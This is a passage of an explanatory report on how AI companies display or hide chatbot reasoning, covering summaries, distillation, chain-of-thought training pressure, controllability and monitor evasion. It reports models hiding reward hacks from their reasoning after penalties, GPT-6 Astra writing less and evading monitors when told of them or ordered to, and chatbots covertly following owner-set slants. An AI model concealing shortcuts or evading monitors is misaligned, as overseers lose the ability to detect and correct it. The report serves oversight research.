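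| DeepSeek | Full reasoning | Full reasoning | – | – | *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, June 2025; Qiu and colleagues, 2025 |
| Alibaba (QwQ-32B) | – | Full reasoning | – | – | VentureBeat, 2025 |
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | – | Full reasoning | – | – | *What Is Reasoning*, August 2026 |

The rows for Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based on accounts from 2025. Any of the four may be out of date, given how often OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their displays. Meta has no row because none of these sources covers its assistant.

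### How a summary gets made

A second model, separate from the reasoning model, summarises the full reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reasoning model does not receive the summary, so it cannot correct one that misrepresents its reasoning. Summaries can also stream to the reader as they are written, according to the same documentation. The summarising model presumably starts before the reasoning has finished, and has to select what to include from the opening paragraphs without access to the conclusion. A remark about the Property Market Institute might seem minor at that point but later determine which studies the reasoning model reads.

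The second model needs its own instructions, which could matter as much as the chatbot's system prompt. An instruction to "summarise the main considerations" would produce a different account of the tenant's case from an instruction to "describe the progress of the task and leave out internal guidelines". Neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's includes the instructions given to the summarising model. OpenAI lets developers choose between concise and detailed summaries where the model supports them, or request the most detailed version available. Those settings control the length, but outsiders can't tell what the summarising model is told to include or omit.

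Displays can also change without announcement. A developer wrote in *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* that summaries vanished from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, on 9 July 2026. Users saw an empty placeholder instead. OpenAI fixed the placeholder, but the summaries came back only as headings.

The developer then gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same puzzle twice, once through Codex and once through the interface that developers pay for by the token. The puzzle was to find one counterfeit coin among 12 with three weighings on a balance scale. Both requests asked for a detailed summary. Codex returned five headings, such as "Designing 12-coin weighing strategy". The paid interface returned whole paragraphs, including one about avoiding ambiguity over which pan of the scale went down. The model generated new reasoning each time, so the two traces would have differed anyway, but that doesn't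 explain why one product returned paragraphs and the other only headings.

If the tenant's chatbot had worked like Codex, her trace might have read "Reviewing evidence on rent caps". That would have been accurate, but she could not have learned from it whose evidence the model reviewed.

Other reports describe summaries that never arrived. *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* (JD42) describes one case, and a reply on OpenAI's forum agreed that the documentation was inconsistent about the setting. A thread about an older model, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, is more worrying for anyone studying political answers. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff called the missing summaries "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the developer had given the model tools. Web search is a tool, so the summary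 was most likely to be missing when the model could look things up, which is when its choice of sources matters. The reply said that OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5 models and planned to do the same for o3.

Users may not know that they are reading a summary. In the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, a user describes the reasoning of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as apparently complete and perfectly legible, and another replies that a summarising model wrote it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first few lines of the visible reasoning on those models are more detailed than the rest. A reader who looks only at the beginning will therefore overestimate how much is shown.

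### What a summary can lose

Only two comparisons of summaries with full reasoning bear directly on this. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the full reasoning of Claude models is about five times as long as the summary shown, and that some summaries miss its substance. In Betley and colleagues' comparison, the summaries made Claude Opus 4.8 look more candid than it was.

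A summary's short length doesn't by itself show that it hides anything important, since full reasoning is very repetitive. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem, and that users would probably understand summaries better. But a summary that gives users the gist may leave out the one sentence about a company's instructions that a reporter is looking for.

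Imagine that the model's full reasoning about rent caps includes this line: "My instructions prefer the Property Market Institute, so I'll begin with its paper on supply." A summarising model with no wish to deceive anyone could turn it into any of the following:

- "I'm comparing recent studies of rent caps." The instruction and the name have both gone.
- "I'm starting with a paper from a specialist research institute." The choice of source survives, but the tenant can't look up the institute, and "specialist" makes it sound like a good choice.
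- "I'm looking at supply first, since it is central to the question." The summary has supplied a reason of its own for a decision that the instruction caused.

The third version does the most harm because it gives the tenant a false explanation, while the others only give her less information. She could not tell it from a faithful summary by looking at her screen.

Repeating the question makes the first kind of loss tolerable. Suppose, to use invented rates, that the full reasoning mentions the instruction in 60% of runs and the summary keeps half of those mentions, so 30% of summaries contain one. A reporter who asked five times would have an 83% chance of seeing the instruction mentioned at least once, compared with 99% if the full reasoning were shown.

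It becomes hopeless if the omission is systematic. A company might tell its summarising model never to reveal the system prompt because it regards the prompt as confidential. Every mention of the Institute would then disappear, however often the reporter asked, even if the company wasn't thinking about housing policy when it wrote the rule. Claude 3.7's notice about missing text would be valuable here, since a summary normally doesn't show where it has left something out.

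A reader also can't catch the omission by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic warns in its documentation that several recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, might refuse such requests, and directs developers to the summaries. The warning covers requests for the model's reasoning, not requests for the chatbot's instructions, such as those Grok's critics made in February 2025.

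A summary can still reveal enough to raise a suspicion, as one did when it included Claude Opus 4.6's shrinking giraffe estimates. The Council's essay pointed out in June 2025 that no tool existed for checking summaries against the full text, and an outsider who can't obtain that text still can't check them. Developers can also still measure how long a model reasoned, which is what Lee and Lai's test for stereotyping requires. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response, and Anthropic charges for the full reasoning whether or not it returns any text.

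### Would an outsider still find the Grok 4 searches?

If another chatbot today began looking up its owner's opinions before giving its own, as Grok 4 did, the chance of anyone noticing would depend mostly on whether the product listed its search queries.

A list of queries would be enough to show a search restricted to the owner's account, and readers would need neither the full reasoning nor technical knowledge to find that strange. The company could publish this list and still keep the reasoning secret. OpenAI already returns most queries to developers, so showing them to ChatGPT's users would presumably take little engineering.

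Links to sources would work less reliably. They would have revealed the answer in which most of Grok's citations concerned Musk's views. But a search that finds nothing useful, like Grok's search for Musk's posts on the New York mayoral election, may leave no link.

ChatGPT's Sources panel would also show only some of what it retrieved. Grok found 19 posts in Willison's run. If a chatbot had a 13% chance of displaying each result, matching the share displayed in RESONEO's count, at least one of 19 posts would appear 93% of the time. But on average only two or three would appear, and a couple of posts by a famous businessman wouldn't look odd in a list about a major conflict. The real selection isn't random, so the chance of any appearing could be much lower.

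Full reasoning of the kind DeepSeek displayed would very probably have revealed Musk's influence on Grok, because Grok also wrote about it. A summary might have revealed it too, since what Willison saw may itself have been condensed and still included Musk's name. But a summary that said only "checking prominent viewpoints" would have hidden it, as would a display of headings like the one Codex users got in July 2026.

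A developer who kept Anthropic's default, an empty reasoning field, would not see the reasoning but might still see the search. When the developer's own software runs the search, it has to receive the query from the model, so the developer could read it there. People using the developer's app would see only what the developer chose to display. Anthropic is also testing a middle option that leaves the reasoning blank but gives developers the short progress notes that some models write between tool calls. A note announcing a search for the owner's posts would reveal as much as the query, but the model might not write one.

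A reporter could therefore learn more with a developer account than with the consumer app, but she would be testing a different product. The app has its own system prompt and search setup, and the coin puzzle showed that the display can differ even when the model is the same. If she found no sign through the developer interface that the model looks up its owner's views, the app might still do so.

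Others would also need to be able to confirm what she saw. Willison was able to reproduce Grok's behavior because xAI had not yet changed the instructions, which it did within days. OpenAI's help page doesn't say that a shared link preserves reasoning or searches, so anyone who finds something similar in ChatGPT should record the screen right away.

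## Why do companies withhold the full reasoning, and do their reasons hold?

On the day it released o1, OpenAI explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) why it was hiding the model's reasoning. It had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning, which required putting no pressure on the model to make its reasoning look good. It also did not want users to see an "unaligned chain of thought". OpenAI admitted that the decision had disadvantages and said it would partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in its answer.

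OpenAI gave the example of monitoring for signs that the model was manipulating the user. A reporter would want to look for the same thing. But the company's monitoring helps only when the model does something the company doesn't want, so it doesn't protect against a slant the company chose.

Companies have since added privacy and speed to their reasons for withholding the full reasoning. In 2024, OpenAI described its concern about competitors as a matter of competitive advantage, but its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats that concern as a safety issue and argues for protecting "exact reasoning traces".

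### What a copier learns from reasoning

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique is common and often legitimate. Companies distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, for example. Elon Musk also acknowledged in court that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*).

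The student predicts each token of the teacher's text from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log(p), where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The penalty is about 0.1 if p was 90% and about 3 if p was 5%. Training adjusts the student to reduce the penalty, so it learns most from tokens it was unlikely to write itself.

A student model trained only on a teacher model's answers has to learn to go straight from a hard maths problem to an answer such as "336". The full reasoning breaks the solution into steps small enough to imitate, and also shows when the teacher checked its work or gave up on an approach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls copying from reasoning one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

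In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) measured how much a model's reasoning helps in training another model. They had Gemini 3 Pro carry out tasks on websites such as a forum and an online shop, then trained a small open model on 2,322 successful attempts. Before training, the small model completed 31.0% of the test tasks. Training on Gemini's actions alone raised that to 33.6%, and training on its actions and reasoning together raised it to 41.5%, so the actions alone accounted for about a quarter of the improvement.

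### How much copying goes on

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, which it said had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and 150,000 to DeepSeek, some of whose prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out. But it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, and the targets it listed for that campaign were coding, tool use and orchestration.

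Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive queries, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably did this to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, Anthropic's private records contained evidence of value steering by DeepSeek that no user of DeepSeek's chatbot could have found in a trace.

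These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in them and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. Sokhansanj doubts that distillation explains much of China's progress, since DeepSeek accounts for about 1% of the reported exchanges yet makes some of the country's most powerful models. He also wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning, but that is out of date. In August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that outsiders could extract it from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a real campaign to do so, which had begun by early July.

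### Does hiding the text prevent copying?

The companies say their defences work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), by the developer O'Shei, reports that when OpenAI attacked its own models, it extracted protected reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei also describes an OpenAI test in which student models learned more about coding and defensive security from exact traces than from summaries.

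But a copier may not need the exact text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, by Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), points out that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, whereas a real copier would keep training the student by trial and error. With that extra training, data that anyone could easily get from closed models improved a student's reasoning as much as stolen full traces did. Copiers can also invent the missing text. *TraceForge* (2026) describes an earlier method that generated reasoning from questions, answers and, optionally, summaries. Students trained on this reasoning did better than those trained on answers alone, and in some settings better than those given the original traces, although coding results were weaker.

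These findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's test, where the student models also had some trial-and-error training after distillation. The difference may come from the tasks or from the amount of extra training. The evidence so far suggests that hiding the full reasoning makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. A company could fairly conclude that it should hide the summaries too, so this criticism doesn't necessarily lead to more openness.

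If the danger lies in the exact wording, a company could change the wording and keep the content. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to do this. It removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which tells a reader little but has a large effect on a student model because the student rarely predicts it. It also puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that led to it. People can follow an argument in that order, but the student struggles to produce a conclusion before working it out.

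A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 54.17 on a maths competition after training on the original traces and 46.88 after training on the rewritten ones. A search for the closest match to each original returned the rewritten version 90.1% of the time and a summary 7.3%. These figures only compare the two versions with each other, so they don't mean that rewriting preserved 90% of the content. Text matching gives a better idea of how much it preserved. At one threshold, it found 91% of the fragments of the originals in the rewritten versions and 18% in the summaries.

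A tenant would therefore be much more likely to see a line about the Property Market Institute in a rewritten trace than in a summary. Rewriting gives only modest protection, though, since the student still learned a good deal. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that any defence is likely to fail if it leaks enough information to reconstruct approximate reasoning, and rewriting deliberately keeps that information.

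A more promising compromise is to release a limited number of traces, since copying a model takes far more of them than checking it for steering. Ding and colleagues cite work in which tens of thousands of traces gave student models reasoning ability comparable to the teacher model's. A reporter who asked 50 political questions 16 times each would need 800. A company could set a total limit and, on request, reveal the full reasoning from a few hundred political conversations that had already taken place. It would learn which conversations people wanted to check only after the model had written the reasoning. A small allowance for each user would fail, because 24,000 fake accounts with ten full traces a month each could collect 240,000 a month.

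### Anthropic's preserved thinking

Companies that hide reasoning still have to feed it back to the model, which may need it later in the conversation. Anthropic encrypts the text in "thinking blocks" and gives these to the developer, whose software returns them with each new request. Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking* says that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation.

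Anthropic's system now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails unless the developer has agreed to let the system drop the affected blocks. The check applies to every developer account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts.

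The change does little direct harm to tests for political steering, because an auditor can still ask the same question in hundreds of new conversations, each with a different system prompt. But she can no longer keep a model's reasoning, change the instructions that came before it and watch what the model does next.

Withholding the full reasoning also helps prevent outsiders from checking the summaries. The finding that some of Claude's summaries miss the substance of its reasoning came from text that researchers had extracted through a flaw, which they reported to the companies. Anthropic had good reason to fix that kind of flaw, but once it is fixed, outsiders will need the company's permission to compare the summaries with the full reasoning again.

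### Dangerous and private material

The same extraction project provides the best evidence that hidden reasoning can contain things that shouldn't be public. The researchers found hazardous information in the reasoning even in some cases where the model refused a malicious request in its visible answer. They also decoded 315,320 blocks that developers had posted online, mostly without knowing what was in them, and recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords, or about one item for every 570 blocks.

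The risk of exposing hazardous material is a sound reason to hide reasoning about weapons or hacking, where a filter that missed one passage could do serious harm, but a poor reason to hide reasoning about rent caps. Anthropic took a narrower approach with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, withholding only the dangerous passages.

The privacy argument partly supports showing the reasoning. Some developers tried to clean their logs before posting them but left private details in the encrypted blocks, which they couldn't read. In other cases the personal information came from the model's memory of the user rather than the user's message. If people could read the reasoning, they could remove such details before sharing it. Anthropic has responded by limiting the use of thinking blocks on several recent models to the account that created them or a linked account. This protects people who share a log without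 needing to hide the reasoning from the person who asked the question.

OpenAI's wish not to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought is harder to reconcile with the public interest. Reasoning that violates a company's stated principles embarrasses the company, but it is also what a reporter checking for steering most needs to see.

### Speed, cost and a clearer product

Anthropic tells developers that leaving out the thinking text "reduces latency, not cost". Faster responses are a reason to leave the text out by default, but users who are willing to wait, or to open the reasoning afterwards, lose nothing by having the option to see it. Cost is an even weaker argument for replacing full reasoning with summaries, since a company has to run a second model to write them.

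The argument for a clearer product also doesn't justify withholding the full reasoning. *What Is Reasoning*, written by a developer who dislikes hidden traces, says their length and confusion are probably a good reason to keep them apart from what users normally see. A panel that stays closed until the user opens it would do this and still make the traces available. Most people will never open it, but an accountability check needs only a few people to read them.

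### The search log is a separate question

These arguments give companies little reason to hide the searches. A list of queries and pages is short, quick to send and easy to read. It can contain private details, such as the home city that ChatGPT adds from memory, but users should be able to see their own details, and the company can remove them from shared links.

The log has some value to a copier. Actions alone slightly improved Lù and Reddy's student model, and MiniMax wanted to copy Claude's use of tools. A model might also write some of its reasoning into a search query. O’Shei reports that OpenAI now scans the text models send to tools for such leaks before developers receive it. But the companies already give developers much of this record, and a copier who wanted it in bulk would get it that way. Showing ordinary users the queries from their own chats would give copiers very little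 they can't already collect.

### What developers object to, and the replies

Developers have complained about hidden reasoning since the day o1 came out. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, objected to paying for tokens he couldn't see and called the policy "a big step backwards" for anyone who needs to know how a model handled a prompt. By 2026 developers were letting models act on their own for long periods, and O’Shei's complaint is about control. He accepts that reasoning is not always reliable, but says that it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and that hiding it lets a bad process run longer.

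OpenAI replied in 2024 that the model would carry useful ideas from its reasoning into its answer. That may help someone learning to solve an equation. It seems of little use for detecting what influenced an answer, because in Young's tests the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned the hint.

Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas and offer the "full intelligence benefits" of thinking while preventing misuse. Those benefits don't address developers' complaint that they have lost a way to check the answers. The model's reasoning improves its answers even if developers see none of the text. Anthropic has been more accommodating on preserved thinking. It acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to edit earlier turns and has built alternatives for the most common ones.

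### Principle or commercial position?

Developers of open-weight models would protect little by hiding the reasoning, because a competitor who can download a model has less need to copy it through its outputs. The fact that they publish it in full therefore doesn't show that they care more about scrutiny. DeepSeek displayed R1's full reasoning but, as far as Qiu and colleagues' paper records, never explained why R1's answers left out so much of it.

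OpenAI is the most informative case because it lets anyone read the full reasoning of gpt-oss but withholds that of its flagship models. Commercial value can explain the difference, and so can danger, since reasoning from a stronger model may contain more hazardous detail. OpenAI's views on clutter and user experience can't explain it, because they presumably apply to both.

Some of the companies' behaviour suggests that their concern about copying is sincere. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) accept copying and dangerous content as legitimate reasons for reluctance. They also report that developers gave raw reasoning to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot risk assessment. A company that wanted to hide its models' reasoning from everyone would not have done that. But METR was looking for dangerous conduct by the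 models, and a company might be less willing to share the reasoning with someone looking for political slant.

Old models offer a better test of whether companies withhold reasoning to prevent copying. Few competitors would want to copy o1 today, so the argument about distillation largely no longer applies to its reasoning. OpenAI could publish o1's full reasoning on a few hundred political questions, after removing anything private or dangerous, with almost no commercial risk. If a company refused to do even that, protection against copying would be a poor explanation for its secrecy.

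## Do traces get cleaned up once they are watched?

A model's reasoning can embarrass the company that made it if it includes a sentence such as "my instructions prefer the Property Market Institute." The company can get rid of such sentences without removing the preference, by editing or hiding the displayed reasoning or by training the model in ways that discourage them. The model may also write less revealing text when its prompt mentions that someone is reading.

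If the company edits only the displayed trace, the original sentence still exists on its servers, where its staff, a court or an auditor could read it. In the other two cases, the model never generated the sentence, so there is nothing to recover.

### Did companies hide traces after an exposure?

xAI changed Grok's system prompt after each of the Grok episodes of 2025. It removed a line in February, and in July it added lines and published them. None of the reports on those episodes describes xAI hiding Grok's searches or reasoning afterwards.

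The companies that cut back their displays in 2025, Google and Anthropic, were not involved in the three best-documented exposures. Anthropic began summarising long reasoning in May 2025, three months after the Grok 3 instruction surfaced and two months before the Grok 4 searches did. The Grok 4 story therefore can't have prompted the change, and the only evidence linking the change to Grok 3 is the timing. Worry about copying would explain that timing at least as well.

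*Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, calls the new summaries "terrible" and accuses the company of not documenting the change. The developer who wrote it suspected Google of another motive, either stopping competitors from learning from Gemini or hiding parts of its dataset.

Even if the dates lined up better, timing couldn't establish motive, because companies change their displays so often that some change will follow almost any scandal within a few months. A display that became vaguer only on the subject that had caused trouble would be much stronger evidence. If Grok had kept listing its searches about mangoes but stopped listing those with Musk's name in them, concerns about clutter or copying couldn't explain the difference. Checking for this would require traces saved before and after the change, on dull subjects as well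 as sensitive ones.

The easiest way for a company to clean up a trace is to edit what users see, which does not damage the reasoning itself. The company avoids embarrassment and can still read the full reasoning. Users may get a tidier screen, but reporters lose a source of leads.

### What happens when training punishes an admission

Training can damage the reasoning. Reasoning models learn partly by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader (which may be a simple program or another language model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some attempts earn a high score through a shortcut, such as making a programming test pass without fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models often write in their reasoning that they are about to take a shortcut, so an obvious remedy is to lower the score whenever they write this.

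In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for stating in its reasoning that it intended to misbehave, the statements disappeared but some of the misconduct continued. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on their paper, argues that developers should never train a model on whatever they use to detect its misbehaviour, because the training teaches it to evade detection.

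Some invented numbers show why this happens. Suppose a shortcut always earns 10 points, while an honest attempt succeeds half the time and so earns 5 on average. The grader deducts 8 points when it notices a shortcut. It notices 90% of those that the reasoning mentions and 20% of the rest. The average scores are:

- shortcut mentioned in the reasoning: 10 − (0.9 × 8) = 2.8
- shortcut not mentioned: 10 − (0.2 × 8) = 8.4
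- honest attempt: 5

The penalty makes open cheating score worse than honest work, as intended. But cheating without mentioning it scores better than either, so training pushes the model to hide its shortcuts. A much harsher penalty of 30 points would cut the score for an unmentioned shortcut to 4, less than honest work earns. The outcome depends on how often the grader catches shortcuts that the model doesn't mention.

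### Google's accidental experiment

Google later produced a similar effect when it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and "not part of any production model", so it does not show that the version of Gemini 4 Argon that people use today learned to hide its shortcuts.

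During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Anyone judging the model by the words in its reasoning would have concluded that cheating had more than halved, when it had probably risen. If the 26% increase applies to the hacks themselves, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So most hacks still left some sign in the reasoning, though apparently in fewer or milder words.

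Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the drop. But the comparison only covers what the model wrote, so it doesn't establish that the penalty also caused the increase in cheating. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

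### Anthropic's mistakes

The AI safety group Redwood Research lists several accidents of this kind at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the system that scored the model. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. With Opus 4, the cause seems to have been confusion within the company about whether to avoid such exposure.

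A grader that was shown a model's reasoning may have ignored it, so exposure does not necessarily mean the reasoning was penalised. Redwood Research does not measure the effect of exposure. Its researcher Ryan guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their thinking into their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but that accidental exposure to graders was not the main cause. He suspects that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answer, so training aimed at one changes the other.

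Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of samples were affected, the chance of finding at least one affected sample among 100 is 99.98%. For the smaller error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, the chance would have been under 1%. Only Anthropic could have run this check, and the public knows about the errors because Anthropic reported them. Redwood credits Anthropic for reporting them and praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from the graders.

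### Penalising the answer may be enough

Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not fully protect it. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) penalised models only for what they wrote in their answers. When models were penalised for admitting a certain form of cheating in the answer, they also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. According to the note, this happened even when the information was relevant to completing the task.

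The experiments used small artificial environments. Rohin Shah pointed out that the cheating probably required little or no reasoning, that the models had only one task to learn, and that the team had designed the scoring to produce the effect. The result shows that training on answers can change the reasoning, but not how often it does so in commercial models.

This possibility matters more for political steering than the accidents do, because companies train their models' political answers on purpose. A company that wants its chatbot to sound neutral will penalise answers that state a preference. If the effect carries over, the reasoning will start to sound neutral too, even though nobody has graded it. Shah's point about easy tasks offers little reassurance here, because a model can also answer a question about rent caps without much reasoning.

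A company also has more reason to protect some admissions than others. Its engineers use the reasoning to find cheating, so they lose a way to catch it if training removes every mention of it. They lose far less if training removes mentions of a slant that the company chose. A rule against grading the reasoning, whatever its subject, would protect both kinds of admission. OpenAI has made this kind of commitment for its frontier reasoning models, but outsiders can't inspect its graders to check whether it complies.

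### How well can a model control its reasoning text?

A model might also leave things out because its instructions tell it to, or because it has information that someone is watching. Both depend on controllability, which is how far a model can change its reasoning text when asked. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a test of this ability, developed in collaboration with OpenAI. The test has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

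The scores were very low, ranging from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models, according to OpenAI's own account, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The study's conference abstract gives the example of solving a genetics problem without writing the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like this 5% of the time. The models generally understood the instructions, and often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking them, but kept doing so.

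Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning slightly raised their controllability scores, and larger models scored somewhat higher. But scores fell when models reasoned for longer or had more trial-and-error training. In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, the score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. It also admitted that it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and promised to publish them for future models as an early warning.

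These results were also good news for reporters, because they suggested that a company couldn't rely on an instruction to keep a name out of its model's reasoning. This fits Duzan and Stickland's finding that models often wrote about an instruction they were supposed to hide.

But not every model available that spring scored low. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody noticed at first because the test did not exist when Google released the model.

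### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

The early warning came within six months, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September. When its reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. The increase appeared across all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. In its own test, the UK AI Security Institute measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol, but it also found that control still weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

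Suppose a company orders its chatbot never to name the Property Market Institute in its reasoning, and the model obeys at the rates above. A reporter who can read the full reasoning from five independent runs has a 92% chance of seeing the name at least once if the model obeys 60.9% of the time, but a 30% chance if it obeys 93% of the time. The actual rates for such an instruction could be quite different, but repeating a question helps much less when a model is good at following orders about its reasoning.

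Astra's controllability rose during trial-and-error training, unlike that of earlier models, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause. The company is "fairly confident" that its grading put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. Even if that is right, training on answers could have changed the reasoning indirectly, an effect that lukemarks and colleagues found.

The increase went along with a greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning. The UK institute measured this with competition mathematics problems, rated by roughly how long they take people. Without writing anything out first, Astra could solve about half of the problems rated at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. If it is roughly right, the model now has to write out its reasoning on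 fewer questions, and the protection that Emmons and colleagues described covers less than it did a year ago.

### Less to read, and less still when told of a monitor

OpenAI also measured monitorability, which is how well a reader or a monitoring program can detect a model's conduct from its reasoning and actions. In these tests Astra performs a task, and a second model answers a question about what it did, for instance whether a hint influenced its answer. The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

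score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the innocent ones.

When the monitor had only the reasoning, it scored lower with Astra than with Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less. Astra's reasoning was more often empty or nearly empty, and it often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. Most of the gap disappeared when Astra reasoned at length. The UK institute adds that Astra writes in a compressed style with more unclear phrases, although its reasoning is generally still understandable.

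The monitor scored higher with Astra than with Sol when it was given only the models' actions and answers. Some of this was a real improvement, because in two of the tests Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In another test, Astra was worse than Sol at hiding what it had done. When the monitor was given everything, it still generally scored lower with Astra.

OpenAI then tested whether mentioning the monitor made a difference. It told Astra to attack a decoy system, because the model rarely did so unprompted. When the prompt didn't mention a monitor, one that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When the prompt stated that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote substantially less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks came with no reasoning text. OpenAI had not asked Astra to avoid detection in this version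 of the test. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

The effect did not appear in every test. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose, mentioning the monitor made little difference to how often it caught the model. Explicitly ordering Astra to avoid detection made a large difference. The monitor then caught it less than 11% of the time on one set of questions, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. So there is now much stronger evidence that a model can keep its reasoning clean on request than that models generally do so when watched.

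OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed to complete a task. When the company gave it difficult mathematics to do in secret alongside a programming job, a monitor with full access always detected this. Even so, OpenAI wrote that if monitorability kept falling like this in future models, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The company has nothing to gain from this decline, since it relies on the reasoning for its own monitoring.

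### Does hiding the reasoning keep it honest?

OpenAI's case for secrecy, first made when it released o1 in 2024, rests partly on the danger of training the reasoning to look good. Roughly, the argument is that if users can read everything a model writes before it answers, they may post screenshots of an offensive remark or a rude comment about a customer, and the company will want to stop it happening again. The easiest way is to train the model to write more presentable reasoning. But Baker and colleagues found that such training can remove a statement from the reasoning without changing the conduct it described. If users never see the reasoning, the company has less reason to tidy it and can keep using it to find out what the model is doing.

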